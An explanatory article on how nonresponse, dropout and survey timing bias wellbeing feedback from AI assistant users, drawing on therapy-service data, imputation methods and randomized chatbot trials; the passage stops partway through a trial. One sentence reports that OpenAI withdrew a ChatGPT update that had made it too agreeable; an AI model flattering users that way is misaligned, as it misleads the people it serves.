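# Nonresponse, dropout and survey timing as sources of bias in wellbeing feedback from AI users

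## How missing answers distort an average wellbeing score

Wellbeing feedback is what users of an AI assistant report about how they are doing or whether the assistant benefits them. Companies and researchers collect it to learn how a product affects people, and companies can also use it to decide what to change. Most users never answer, so the average score includes only those who do. This respondent mean can differ greatly from the average over all users. For example, it is too high if people whose wellbeing is getting worse answer less often than others.

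Some feedback comes from inside the product. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced a break reminder that appears during long sessions with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Pressing "This was helpful" is a limited form of feedback that only people in long sessions can give. Other feedback comes from questionnaires that the same people fill in more than once. For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed about 2,000 users of its assistant Claude. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company ran the survey in March 2026 and went back to some of those users in September, with questions on life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships.

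Ratings of single replies, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, concern the reply and reveal little about the person. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that collecting human judgments to train AI models is much like running a survey. The answers have to be accurate, and the people who give them have to represent the population whose views matter. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and it now wants to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether a user liked an answer in the moment. That aim is sensible, but a long-term measure depends on people staying long enough to answer, and more of them may leave the longer it runs.

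Psychotherapists have long used repeated questionnaires, a practice known as routine outcome monitoring or measurement-based care. Patients fill in a short symptom scale at each visit, commonly the PHQ-9, which has nine questions on depression. The therapist watches whether the score falls and may rethink the treatment if it rises. When a patient stops coming, their scores stop too, and the clinic's later averages leave them out. A therapist at least notices the absence and may telephone, while a company with millions of users has only a missing entry in its data.

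### Where the answers go missing

Suppose a company wants to know the average wellbeing of everyone who used its assistant in March, but by June it has scores for only some of them. A score can be missing because the user has left the service. Other users stayed but never saw the survey prompt (the message, inside or outside the product, that asks for an answer), perhaps because the company shows it only after certain kinds of chat. Others saw the prompt and closed it, or filled in most of the questionnaire but skipped the question about loneliness.

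Nonresponse occurs when someone receives a survey but closes the prompt without answering or skips a single question. Attrition is the loss of people between one measurement and the next, because they leave the service or stop answering. If the company never prompted a user, the missing answer is neither nonresponse nor attrition, because the company caused it by not asking.

The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) points out that researchers can compare people who drop out after a first survey with those who stay, because both groups answered the first survey. Researchers can't make this comparison for users who ignored the first prompt, because they have no answers from them.

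### Three kinds of missingness

Why answers are missing matters as much as how many are missing. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976 and that *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) sets out formally. Let Y be a user's wellbeing score, whether or not anyone collects it, and let X be everything the company has on record for all users, such as past use. The scheme classifies missing answers by what the chance of answering depends on.

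- Missing completely at random: whether an answer is missing is unrelated to anything about the person, so the chance of an answer is the same for every X and Y. Example: a server fault wipes out a random tenth of the replies.
- Missing at random: whether an answer is missing depends only on things on record, so the chance of an answer varies with X, but among people with the same X it does not vary with Y. Example: light users answer less than heavy users, but among users with equally many sessions those having a bad month answer as often as those having a good one.
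- Missing not at random: the chance of an answer depends on Y itself, even among people with the same X. Example: two users have identical logs, one of them has become depressed, and that one closes the prompt because the question is painful.

The name "missing at random" misleads many people because it covers cases where the respondents are far from a random sample. If light users are also less happy, the plain respondent mean is wrong in the second example too. The company can correct it by averaging the scores within each level of use and weighting each average by that level's share of all users. No weighting of this kind is enough to correct the mean in the third example.

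Which label applies also depends on what the company has recorded. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, stress that both "at random" and "not at random" are relative to a particular set of variables. If a decline in wellbeing shows up fully in the session logs, the blanks are missing at random if the company keeps the logs and missing not at random if it deletes them. Mathur and colleagues also prove that using every recorded variable can add bias, because an auxiliary variable (something on record for everyone that helps predict the missing answers) can create a dependence that was not there before. In their analysis of changes in sexual identity among people in Stockholm, wrongly including income pulled the estimated effects toward zero.

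Most corrections in use assume, explicitly or implicitly, that answers are missing at random, meaning that the chance of responding doesn't depend on the outcome after allowing for the available covariates. Sverchkov notes in *Testing bias of mean estimates due to not missing at random nonresponse* that this assumption often fails in practice. It could plausibly fail in wellbeing surveys because low mood may make people less willing to respond.

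### The size of the bias

A short derivation gives the error in the respondent mean. Each user has a score Y and a response probability p, the chance that this user answers. In a large group, the number of answers will be close to the sum of all the p's, and the total of the collected scores will be close to the sum of p × Y. Dividing both by the number of users gives

respondent mean ≈ average(p × Y) / average(p)

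Now subtract the true mean, average(Y), and put everything over the same denominator:

bias ≈ [average(p × Y) − average(p) × average(Y)] / average(p)

The expression in square brackets is the definition of the covariance of p and Y, a number that is positive when people with higher scores tend to have higher response probabilities and zero when the two have no linear relation. So

bias ≈ Cov(p, Y) / average(p)

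The approximation sign is there because the actual number of answers varies a little by chance, which hardly matters with hundreds of them.

Take 1,000 users of an assistant. Most are stable, and a fifth are deteriorating.

| Group | Users | Score (of 10) | Response probability p | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 800 | 7 | 40% | 320 |
| Deteriorating | 200 | 3 | 10% | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 6.20 on average | 34% on average | 340 |

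In this example, 800 users score 7 and 200 deteriorating users score 3, so the true mean is (800 × 7 + 200 × 3) / 1,000 = 6.20. Only 320 of the first group and 20 of the second respond, so the respondent mean is (320 × 7 + 20 × 3) / 340 = 6.76, which is 0.56 too high. The covariance between response probability (p) and score (Y) is average(p × Y) − average(p) × average(Y) = 2.30 − 0.34 × 6.20 = 0.192. Dividing this by the average response probability, 0.34, gives the same gap of 0.56. The respondent mean is too high because deteriorating users make up 20% of the population but only about 6% of respondents.

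The error also changes over time, so the company can't ignore the level and rely on the trend. Suppose that next month another 100 stable users start to deteriorate, and each group keeps the same response rate and average score as before. The true mean drops by 0.40, from 6.20 to 5.80, but the respondent mean drops by only 0.15, from 6.76 to 6.61, because most of the users who got worse don't respond.

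The gap between 40% and 10% can arise even if unhappy users are as willing to reply as other users. Because the company wants the average over all 1,000 users, p has to account for whether a user is still there, whether the company shows them the prompt, and whether they reply. Suppose all the stable users stay and see the prompt, and 40% of them reply. Of the 200 deteriorating users, half have left, and half of the remaining 100 never see the prompt. If 40% of the last 50 reply, that is 20 replies, or 10% of the original 200. The response rate among people who saw the prompt is 40% in both groups, so an analyst who looked only at the prompt log would find no difference in willingness to answer. The analyst might conclude that the average was unbiased, but it would still have the same bias of 0.56.

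### One set of answers, several possible truths

The company in the example does not see the table above. It sees 320 sevens, 20 threes and 660 blanks. Quite different populations would produce exactly that:

| Users who would score 7 / 3 | Share of sevens who answer | Share of threes who answer | True mean | Bias of the respondent mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 / 200 | 40% | 10% | 6.20 | +0.56 |
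| 941 / 59 | 34% | 34% | 6.76 | 0 |
| 960 / 40 | 33% | 50% | 6.84 | −0.08 |

In the middle row, the blanks are missing completely at random and the respondent mean is right. In the other two rows, assuming the company has no other data on record, the blanks are missing not at random, and the respondent mean is too high in one row and too low in the other. The company cannot tell from the 340 answers which row is correct, and having a million users with the same proportions would not help.

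Molenberghs and colleagues proved that any model in which answers are missing not at random has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the observed data exactly as well. Any statistical model of incomplete data has one part that describes the observed answers and how often each pattern of blanks occurs, and another that describes the unseen answers given the observed ones. Only the first part can be checked against the data. One can therefore fit a model in which answers are missing not at random, then replace its description of the unseen answers with the one that missing at random would imply. The fit stays the same, but the predictions for the unseen answers generally change.

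Tests that claim to tell the two apart rely on further assumptions. For example, an analyst who is sure that wellbeing scores in the whole population follow a bell curve could notice that the lower tail of the answers is too thin and infer that low scorers are missing. But the population itself may have a thin lower tail. The inference depends on the assumed shape, which, as Molenberghs and colleagues point out, the data alone cannot establish. To get any further, a company needs information from outside the answers, or it has to state an assumption openly and see how much the result depends on it, as weighting and bounds do in different ways.

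### Why a higher response rate may not help

The natural remedy is to get more people to answer. Here is what various efforts would do to the 1,000 users.

| Change | p, stable | p, deteriorating | Response rate | Respondent mean | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 34% | 6.76 | +0.56 |
| Both groups double | 80% | 20% | 68% | 6.76 | +0.56 |
| Reminders move only stable users | 60% | 10% | 50% | 6.84 | +0.64 |
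| Both groups gain 10 points | 50% | 20% | 44% | 6.64 | +0.44 |
| Extra effort on deteriorating users | 40% | 40% | 40% | 6.20 | 0 |
| Both groups at 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 6.20 | 0 |

Doubling everyone's response probability leaves the bias unchanged, because it doubles both the covariance between response probability and wellbeing and the average response probability that the covariance is divided by. Reminders that work only on contented people make the bias worse. The survey with a 10% response rate gives an unbiased average, though with more random noise because fewer people reply, while the survey with a 68% response rate gives a biased one.

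Real surveys support this to a fair degree. The National Research Council cites a 2008 compilation by Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva of 59 studies that could measure nonresponse bias. The nonresponse rate had very little correlation with the bias. The Council also describes a Pew Research Center polling experiment in which a five-day survey got a 25% response rate and a longer, more rigorous one got 50%. The two surveys gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven.

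Evidence from health surveys is less reassuring. In a Belgian health survey with a response rate of 61.4%, the estimate of poor health was 19% lower than in the country's census, which 96.5% of people answered. In a large US health study, people who did not take part in a photographic eye examination were 59% more likely to report poor or fair health than respondents to the main survey. In both cases the bias runs in the same direction as in the example, and health is much closer to wellbeing than most of what pollsters ask about.

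The response rate still matters, because the bias also equals the share of people who did not answer times the difference between respondents' and nonrespondents' means (in the example, 0.66 × 0.86, or 0.56 using unrounded figures). If 96.5% answer, the other 3.5% would have to be extraordinarily different to move the average much. The response rates that in-product questions can expect give much weaker protection against bias. The National Research Council also warns that making the response rate a target can push survey staff toward the easiest remaining people to reach, which is how a real survey can produce the result in the third row of the table.

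### Who does not answer

Whether p and Y are correlated is an empirical question. The broadest recent evidence on the psychology of nonresponse comes from *The Psychological and Personality-Based Underpinnings of Survey Nonresponse* (Dutwin, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers measured 20 traits in 5,818 members of AmeriSpeak, a US panel that recruits households by random sampling, and compared each trait with the share of survey invitations each person had accepted over the previous six months. Fourteen traits predicted participation when considered individually. Eight still predicted it after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region, which are the variables usually used in survey weights.

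Narcissism had the largest association with participation. Each extra point on an eight-point scale went with 26% lower participation, or 15% lower after the adjustment, but the scale was not very reliable, and Dutwin and colleagues advise caution with it. Each extra point of authoritarianism went with 7% lower participation, and each extra point of conscientiousness with about 2% higher participation. Neuroticism and fear are probably more relevant to wellbeing. Both predicted lower participation before the adjustment but not after it, so ordinary demographic weighting might remove the bias linked to them, at least in a panel like this one.

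However, the panel is unusually cooperative. Its cumulative response rate was 9%, counting everyone who declined to join, quit, or ignored the trait questionnaire. The analysis leaves out panelists who quit before that questionnaire, so it is missing the most reluctant people. Saw and Kapteyn (2025), in *Personality traits, panel tenure, survey topic, and context*, grouped members of two US online panels by their patterns of missed surveys and likewise found that conscientious people missed fewer. If conscientious people also tend to report higher wellbeing, their higher response rate alone would raise the average.

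Traits are fairly fixed, so changes in people's state are a bigger concern for a company tracking wellbeing. The evidence on these is mixed. Qureshi, Hays and Herman (2024), in *Dropout in a Longitudinal Survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, followed online workers with back pain. Of the 1,678 who answered at the start, 983 answered after three months and 703 after six, despite weekly reminders and a payment of $5 per survey. Those with more pain were less likely to return at three months (odds ratio 0.75, where 1 would mean no difference), as were those with more health conditions. Averaging only the people who returned would make the group look healthier than it was.

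*Dark Triad and Resilience to Personal Loss*, a study of people affected by the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria, lost 44.7% of its respondents between two questionnaires. Life satisfaction did not significantly predict who stayed, but the odds ratio was 1.04 per point (95% interval 0.99 to 1.09), so more satisfied people may still have been modestly more likely to stay.

*Living happily ever after* reports on the Netherlands Twin Register, which has surveyed Dutch twins and their families for decades. People with higher wellbeing completed slightly more surveys (a standardized coefficient of 0.02), but so did people with more anxious and depressed symptoms (0.11), although one would expect these associations to run in opposite directions. The register's average wellbeing score and average symptom score would therefore both be slightly too high.

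Distress can plausibly lower response rates by making a questionnaire more of a burden, or raise them by giving people something they want to report. Dutwin and colleagues found that panelists who felt they had no control over politics answered slightly more often, which the researchers interpreted as a wish to be heard. Ratings of chatbot replies may be similarly skewed if dissatisfied users are more likely to submit them.

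## Patients who stop filling in questionnaires: evidence from two therapy programmes

Surveys rarely show how the people who didn't answer were doing, but data from two therapy services give a better idea than most. In England, researchers could look up recent symptom scores for nearly all the patients whose other questionnaires were missing. In Australia, an online clinic lacked final scores for more than a third of its patients, so researchers used how much of the course each of them had done to estimate the missing scores.

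### Doncaster and Newham

In 2006 two psychological therapy services opened in Doncaster, in Yorkshire, and Newham, in inner London, as pilots for a national program. Doncaster relied on guided self-help, mostly by telephone. In Newham most patients saw a therapist for cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that keep depression and anxiety going. Clark, Layard and colleagues evaluated the services' first 13 months in *Improving access to psychological therapy* (2009).

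Patients filled in the PHQ-9 and a seven-question anxiety scale, the GAD-7, at every session. If someone stopped coming, the researchers used the scores from their last session. Patients received a broader symptom questionnaire, the CORE-OM, and one about employment only at the first assessment, at every sixth session and at the end of treatment. The average Doncaster patient had 4.9 sessions, so many who left early never reached the second round. Among patients who came at least twice, the share with a score at the end of treatment was as follows.

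| Questionnaire | Doncaster (1,654 patients) | Newham (249 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 and GAD-7, every session | 99.6% | 88.3% |
| CORE-OM, occasional | 6% | 56% |
| Employment, occasional | 27% | 54% |

Clark and colleagues then compared how far depression and anxiety scores had fallen in patients who had completed the CORE-OM both before and after treatment and in those who had not. They did the same with the employment questionnaire. Patients with complete questionnaires had improved significantly more in every comparison except depression in Doncaster when split by the CORE-OM, which only 92 patients there had completed. Measured in standard deviations, patients with complete questionnaires improved on average 1.72 times as much as the rest, with a range from 1.09 to 2.47.

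As a rough illustration, suppose Newham had final scores only for the 56% of patients who completed the CORE-OM, and they improved by 1.72 units for every 1 unit among the others. The true average improvement would be 0.56 × 1.72 + 0.44 × 1 = 1.40 units, so a published average of 1.72 would overstate it by about 23%. With scores from only 27% of patients, as for employment in Doncaster, the same ratio would lead to an overstatement of about 44%.

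Part of the gap may come from timing. Patients with complete questionnaires had attended more sessions, and sessions were typically about two weeks apart. Someone who left after the second session therefore has a "final" score from early on, when they had had little time to improve with or without therapy. How that person felt two months later is unknown. The comparison shows that patients with missing questionnaires had improved less when the service last saw them, but not that they did worse in the long run.

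Even so, the evidence is unusually direct, because the researchers did not have to guess the scores. The design is rare because it requires two measures of the same people, one nearly complete and one with many gaps. Services that collect the nearly complete measure have little reason to keep the other, and without it they can't check the incomplete measure. Doncaster and Newham had both because they gave some questionnaires at every session and others only occasionally.

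The sites also ran a follow-up survey, by post and then by telephone, an average of 42 weeks after treatment. The differences here were much smaller than where the questionnaire was missing because the patient had left. In Doncaster, 51% of the patients contacted answered. Their depression scores had averaged 7.4 at the end of treatment, against 7.5 for all the site's treated patients, a difference that Clark and colleagues report as statistically significant. In Newham, 36% answered. They had ended treatment with much the same scores as everyone else, though with only 60 respondents a modest difference would be hard to detect. So a low response rate did not produce a large bias in this survey, at least judging by the patients' earlier scores.

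### Whom England's recovery rate leaves out

The pilots grew into a national service, now called NHS Talking Therapies, which still collects symptom scores at every session. According to OpenSAFELY's *Introducing our series on publicly available mental health data*, the service has scores from before and after treatment for 98% of treated patients. It gets its patient experience questionnaire back from only about 10%. A likely reason is that patients fill in the symptom scales as part of the appointment but can ignore the experience questionnaire without affecting their treatment. A survey prompt in a chatbot is more like the experience questionnaire, because users can ignore it and carry on.

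The 98% also applies only to people who had a course of treatment, which NHS England's *Service standards* defines as two or more sessions. The headline recovery rate has the same restriction. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance May 2026* (2026) defines it as the share of referrals that ended below the clinical threshold, among those that finished a course and started with symptoms severe enough to count as a clinical case.

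The restriction excludes most referrals. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026) records 160,175 referrals that ended that month, of which 58,029 had finished a course. Of those who finished, 55,518 had started as clinical cases, and 26,698 of these reliably recovered, meaning that their scores fell below the threshold and improved by more than the scales' margin of error. The published recovery rate is therefore 48.1%, but only 16.7% of all the referrals that ended were reliable recoveries. This lower figure is not a fair measure of the therapy either, because it counts as failures people who never started treatment, including some whom the service judged unsuitable.

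The Doncaster records partly show who was left out of the denominator. Excluding people whom the service found unsuitable or was still dealing with, 877 never attended and 571 came once. Of those who came once, 44% agreed with the service that they needed no more treatment there, 22% decided on their own to stop, and 34% stopped coming and could not be reached. The nearly complete scores in the table above therefore cover only 1,654 of 3,102 people, or 53%.

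A missing score has a different effect once a patient has finished a course of treatment. NHS Digital's *Impact of methodological changes Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) reports* attributes large falls in some providers' recovery rates to missing scores. This would make sense if the rates include patients without a final score and count them as not recovered. A provider would then have a strong reason to collect final scores, but its rate would not fall when someone gives up after one session.

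PoliticsHome reported that therapists consider NHS England's figures for the service misleading because they include hundreds of thousands of people who drop out without any follow-up. The Strategy Unit (2026) quotes a warning in the service's own manual against changing practice only to do better on national standards.

### An online clinic with a third of its final scores missing

MindSpot is a national online mental health clinic in Australia. Its Wellbeing Course teaches CBT in five modules over eight weeks to people with depression and anxiety. In *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy*, Karin, Crane and colleagues (2021) analyzed 6,701 patients who started the course over 30 months. The clinic asked for symptom scores before the course and at four, eight and 20 weeks. Despite weekly emails and telephone prompts, 2,430 patients (36%)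 gave no answers at eight weeks, which the researchers treated as the end of treatment.

The best predictor of a missing score was adherence, which Karin and colleagues measured as the number of modules a patient had opened or downloaded.

| Modules completed | Patients | Missing at eight weeks | Estimated fall in depression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,102 | 10% | 49% |
| 4 | 653 | 49% | 42% |
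| 3 | 718 | 78% | 35% |
| 2 | 715 | 92% | 33% |
| 1 | 513 | 95% | 29% |

These percentages imply that about 86% of the patients who answered had finished all five modules, compared with about 17% of those who did not answer. The average of the answers therefore mostly reflects patients who finished.

Patients with more severe symptoms at the start were also more likely to be missing. Among patients above the clinical cut-offs for both depression and anxiety, 40% were missing, compared with 32% of the others. But severity was a weak predictor. On a standard measure of fit, the number of modules completed accounted for about 60% of the variation in who was missing, and initial depression for about 1%. Younger patients were also missing more often.

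The last column of the table includes only patients who answered, and its lower rows are based on few of them. Only about 26 of the 513 people who did one module gave a score at eight weeks, and the 95% interval for their improvement is 13% to 45%. The figure for three modules is more reliable, as it is based on roughly 160 people, and its interval (28% to 42%) is entirely below the 48% to 51% for people who finished. General distress followed a similar pattern, falling by 38% among those who finished and 18% among those who did one module. The pattern was less regular for anxiety, which fell by 49% among those who finished, 35% among those who did three modules and 40% among those who did one.

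Everyone in this comparison answered at about eight weeks, so it mostly avoids the timing problem in the English data. People who did less of the course had improved less by then. Doing less may have limited their improvement, but people who were not getting better may also have lost interest in the modules. The direction of cause doesn't matter for estimating missing scores, as long as adherence predicts the outcome.

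### Filling in the missing scores

Among other methods, Karin and colleagues used multiple imputation, which fills in each missing score several times with different plausible values. It works roughly as follows for depression scores at MindSpot.

1. Take the patients who answered at eight weeks and fit a model that predicts their scores from things on record for everyone, such as the score before treatment and the number of modules completed.
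2. The model's coefficients are uncertain because they come from a limited number of patients. Draw one set of coefficients at random from the range that fits the data.
3. For each missing patient, calculate a predicted score and add a random error of the size that the model typically makes. Two missing patients with identical records then get different scores, as two real patients would.
4. Calculate the average over all 6,701 patients, using real scores where they exist and imputed ones where they don't.
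5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 20, and take the average of the results.

Filling each gap once with the best prediction would give nearly the same average, but the analysis would then treat guesses as real answers and understate the uncertainty. The repetitions correct for this. With m filled-in data sets, the variance of the final average is

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average squared standard error within the data sets and B is the variance between their averages. As an invented example, suppose five data sets give averages of 7.0, 7.1, 7.2, 7.3 and 7.4, each with a standard error of 0.1. Then W is 0.01, B is 0.025, and the total variance is 0.01 + 1.2 × 0.025 = 0.04. The combined estimate is 7.2 with a standard error of 0.2, twice what any single data set would suggest.

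None of this helps if the model in step 1 leaves out an important variable. If it leaves out adherence, a patient who stopped after one module gets a score typical of the people who answered, most of whom finished the course. The choice of variables made a large difference at MindSpot. The table shows the average depression score that different methods assigned to the missing patients, who had averaged 13.1 before treatment on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27.

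| Information used to replace the missing scores | Estimated score at eight weeks |
|---|---|
| Average of the patients who answered | 6.3 |
| Age, gender, employment, relationship or education | 6.3 |
| Depression before treatment | 6.9 |
| Modules completed | 8.1 |
| Modules completed and symptoms before treatment | 8.8 |
| The same two, by multiple imputation | 8.8 |
| Each patient's last recorded score | 10.4 |
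| Each patient's score before treatment | 13.1 |

The researchers' figure of 39% applies only to the missing patients and is the gap between 6.3 and 8.8 as a percentage of 6.3. These patients still appear to have improved, but by 4.3 points instead of the 6.8 one would assume from the patients who answered. Since they were 36% of the total, the average over all patients rises by about 0.36 × 2.5 = 0.9 points, from 6.3 to 7.2. The corresponding gaps were 29% on the general distress scale and 24% on the anxiety scale.

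Younger patients were missing more often, but adjusting for age made no difference because age did not predict how much people improved. Relationship status was of limited use because patients in a relationship, though they improved more, were only slightly less likely to be missing. An auxiliary variable corrects the average only if it is related both to whether people answer and to what their answers would be. Adherence, taken from the clinic's logs, met both conditions, so adjusting for it alone corrected the average more than adjusting for five demographic variables.

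The last two rows use cruder methods. Carrying the last recorded score forward assumes that patients did not change after they stopped answering, and using the score before treatment assumes that they never improved. The English sites in effect carried the last score forward too, but their scores were more recent because they measured at every session, while MindSpot measured only once between the start and end of treatment.

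### Whether adherence explains enough

The 2,430 missing scores are unknown, so the 8.8 could be wrong. It is correct only if the scores are missing at random once adherence and initial symptoms are taken into account. Karin and colleagues call adherence a "nonignorable" cause of missing data, a term statisticians usually reserve for data that are missing not at random, but their correction assumes the scores are missing at random given those two factors.

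The study's internal checks can't show whether this holds. The researchers divided the patients into five random groups and found the same predictors in each, so the link with adherence is unlikely to be a fluke. But final scores were missing for the same reasons in every group, so any resulting bias would appear in all five. The statistical methods also agreed closely, but they all predicted the missing scores from the same records, so they could share the same bias.

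Imputation based on modules completed is least reliable for patients who did very few, because a handful of respondents represent hundreds of people. Suppose 1,000 patients did one module. 200 quit because they felt better and would score 4, while 800 got no better and would score 13, so the true average is 11.2. Suppose also that only 50 patients answer, about the same share as at MindSpot. If 25 come from each group, their average is 8.5, and the imputation gives the missing patients about the same score, which is far too low. If 48 of the 50 come from the group that got no better, the average is 12.6 and the imputed scores are too high. The imputation cannot separate the two groups because all these patients did the same number of modules.

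The English data make it more plausible that the correction goes in the right direction. In Doncaster and Newham, where researchers had the scores, patients with missing questionnaires had improved less and attended fewer sessions. This doesn't validate the figure of 8.8, which comes from a different kind of therapy in another country.

A company could use its own logs in the same way, with sessions or active days in place of modules, but usage is probably a poorer guide to wellbeing than adherence. Patients are supposed to finish MindSpot's fixed-length course, so stopping early is a useful signal. Lower use of an AI assistant is harder to interpret because there is no set endpoint. The person may have solved the problem that brought them to it, switched to a competitor or become too depressed to bother, and heavy use is not necessarily a good sign either.

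### Leaving because one feels better

Some patients stop treatment because they have recovered enough. If most of the missing patients were like this, the average among those who answered would make patients' outcomes look worse than they were, not better. Lawler, Earley and colleagues (2021), in *Dropout From an Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Intervention*, note growing evidence that patients don't always need to complete a set number of modules to benefit.

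Researchers who have asked people why they left treatment have found that a minority did so because they had improved. In *Exploring dropout in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia*, between 8% and 10% of participants said they had stopped because they had improved sufficiently. The share was higher among the depressed adolescents in *Pragmatic Quasi-Experimental Controlled Trial Evaluating the Outcomes of Blended CBT*. Of the 58 who dropped out, 14 left because their depression had eased, but another 24 left because they needed more intensive care, in some cases after a suicide attempt. A survey of people who completed the treatment would exclude both groups, and the group doing badly was larger.

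Other studies also find people leaving for opposite reasons. In *Use of tailoring features and reasons for dropout*, one student left an online course after quickly feeling well, another got worse and went to a psychologist, and a third said it was hard to concentrate when tired and depressed. Hanevik, Røvik and colleagues (2023), in *Client predictors of therapy dropout in a primary care setting*, cite earlier research in which both severe and mild symptoms predicted dropout, and suggest that treatment can seem unmanageable to some patients and unnecessary to others. Among their own 526 Norwegian patients, initial severity did not predict dropout, but this could be because opposite tendencies cancelled out.

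Patients who say they are better may also be mistaken, or may be looking for a polite way to leave. *‘I Just Stopped Going’*, a study of adolescents in treatment for depression, classified ten as having left because they had got what they needed. In another case, a girl told her therapist that she was better and stopped coming. The therapist did not think her problems were resolved and suspected that the sessions had stirred up painful feelings.

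Symptom scores are more informative than stated reasons, and they suggest that people who leave early do worse on average. In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, 12% of patients who dropped out had recovered, compared with 60% of those who completed therapy. Clarkson, Giebel and colleagues (2016), in *Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans*, found that 17% of dropouts and 57% of completers recovered from depression. In *Outpatient Psychotherapy Improves Symptoms and Reduces Health Care Costs*, German outpatients who left early improved by around 0.4 standard deviations for depression, but those who finished as planned improved considerably more.

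These gaps arise partly from how researchers define dropout. Hanevik and colleagues, for example, did not count patients as dropouts if they reached their goals early and agreed with the therapist to stop. This rule is reasonable for a clinic, but it counts many people who left because they felt better as having completed treatment, which makes the remaining dropouts look worse. A company that sees only that an account is inactive can't make this distinction, so its lost users will probably include more people who were satisfied than a clinic's dropouts do.

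Dropouts' scores are also incomplete. The veterans' service collected scores at every session, yet it had both an initial and a later score for only 91 of its 170 dropouts, compared with 138 of 156 completers. Reasons for leaving are even harder to obtain. Therapists in the Norwegian service could not reach 36% of dropouts, and in the online depression trial *Internet-Delivered Interpersonal Psychotherapy Versus Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Adults*, 96% of dropouts gave no reason. Estimates of how many people leave because they feel better therefore come from the few who were willing to explain, which may be easier for people who left happy than for those who left in despair.

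## Randomized trials of chatbot use in which dropout differs between groups

A therapy service's records cannot show how its patients would have fared without treatment, because all of them were treated. In a randomized trial, researchers can make that comparison because they assign people to groups by chance. With enough people, the groups start out alike in mood, age, health and everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference in average wellbeing comes from the treatment or from luck.

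That reasoning applies to everyone the researchers assigned, but not to the smaller set of people who answer the final questionnaire, because the treatment may have affected who answers. Differential attrition occurs when the groups differ in how many people drop out or in what kinds of people do. It can create a difference between the groups when the treatment had no effect, or hide a real effect.

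### Comparing two versions of an assistant

A company runs the same kind of trial when it randomly assigns users to two versions of an assistant and compares their survey scores. The makers of the therapy chatbot Woebot ran a similar trial in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, giving 81 people a version with generative AI and 79 people a version that followed fixed rules.

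Suppose a company tests three versions of a chatbot on 1,000 users each, and none of the versions changes anyone's wellbeing. Each group has the same mix as the earlier example, 800 users at 7 and 200 at 3, so its true mean is 6.20.

| Version | Response probability, users at 7 | Response probability, users at 3 | Response rate | Respondent mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 6.20 |
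| B, which unhappy users tend to abandon | 40% | 10% | 34% | 6.76 |
| C, which unhappy users tend to stay with | 30% | 50% | 34% | 5.82 |

Version B scores 0.56 points higher than A only because it drives unhappy users away. It also scores 0.94 points higher than C, although B and C have identical response rates. Unequal dropout is a clear warning of bias, but the comparison with C shows that a comparison can be unfair even when dropout is equal.

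The difference between two respondent means equals the true effect plus the difference between their biases. If unhappy users had been as reluctant to answer under A as under B, both means would have been 0.56 too high and the difference between them would still have been correct.

### Lee's trimming bounds

The economist David Lee published a way of working out how much damage unequal dropout could have done. Suppose 80% of users answer under version A and 70% under version B, with 1,000 users in each group. Assume also that anyone who would answer under B would answer under A as well. The 700 people who answered under B are then all of a type that answers under either version. Among the 800 who answered under A, about 700 are of this type and 100 answered only because they got A. These extra respondents make up 100/800, or 12.5%, of A's answers. In general the share is

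(higher response rate − lower response rate) / higher response rate

Nobody can identify these 100 people, so the method is applied to both extremes. Suppose that 100 people under A scored 3, 200 scored 5, 300 scored 7 and 200 scored 9, while the average under B was 6.30.

| Answers counted under A | Number | Mean | Difference from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 800 | 6.50 | +0.20 |
| Without the top 12.5% | 700 | 6.14 | −0.16 |
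| Without the bottom 12.5% | 700 | 7.00 | +0.70 |

Version A could therefore be slightly worse than B or considerably better. If B had averaged 6.00, the range would have been +0.14 to +1.00, so A would have been better even at the low end. The range covers only the effect on the 70% of users who would answer under either version, not the effect on the others, who may include the people a version harmed most.

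The method also assumes that assignment affects response in only one direction. Suppose 20% of users would answer only under A, and another 10% would answer only under B because A annoys them. The response rates are still 80% and 70%, but only 60% of users would answer under either version. The correct trim would be 25% of A's answers and 14% of B's. The company can't check whether this has happened, because no user is in both groups.

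The assumption matters most when the two groups have equal response rates. The formula then trims nothing and gives a single number instead of a range, even if the groups lost entirely different kinds of people, as in the comparison of B and C.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users in the United States to abstain from AI assistants, randomly assigning 306 to fourteen days and 319 to one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant websites. All 625 people used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed in advance to abstain for $40 a week. Some people declined this offer, which makes the sample less typical of ChatGPT users but doesn't unbalance the groups, because they left before random assignment.

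At the end of the two weeks, 263 people in the fourteen-day group (85.9%) answered the survey, against 237 in the one-day group (74.3%). The researchers had chosen a one-day control group partly to keep dropout even. The difference in payment may explain why this didn't fully work. Everyone could earn $22.25 for the surveys, but people who abstained fully could earn another $80 in the fourteen-day group and $5.71 in the control group.

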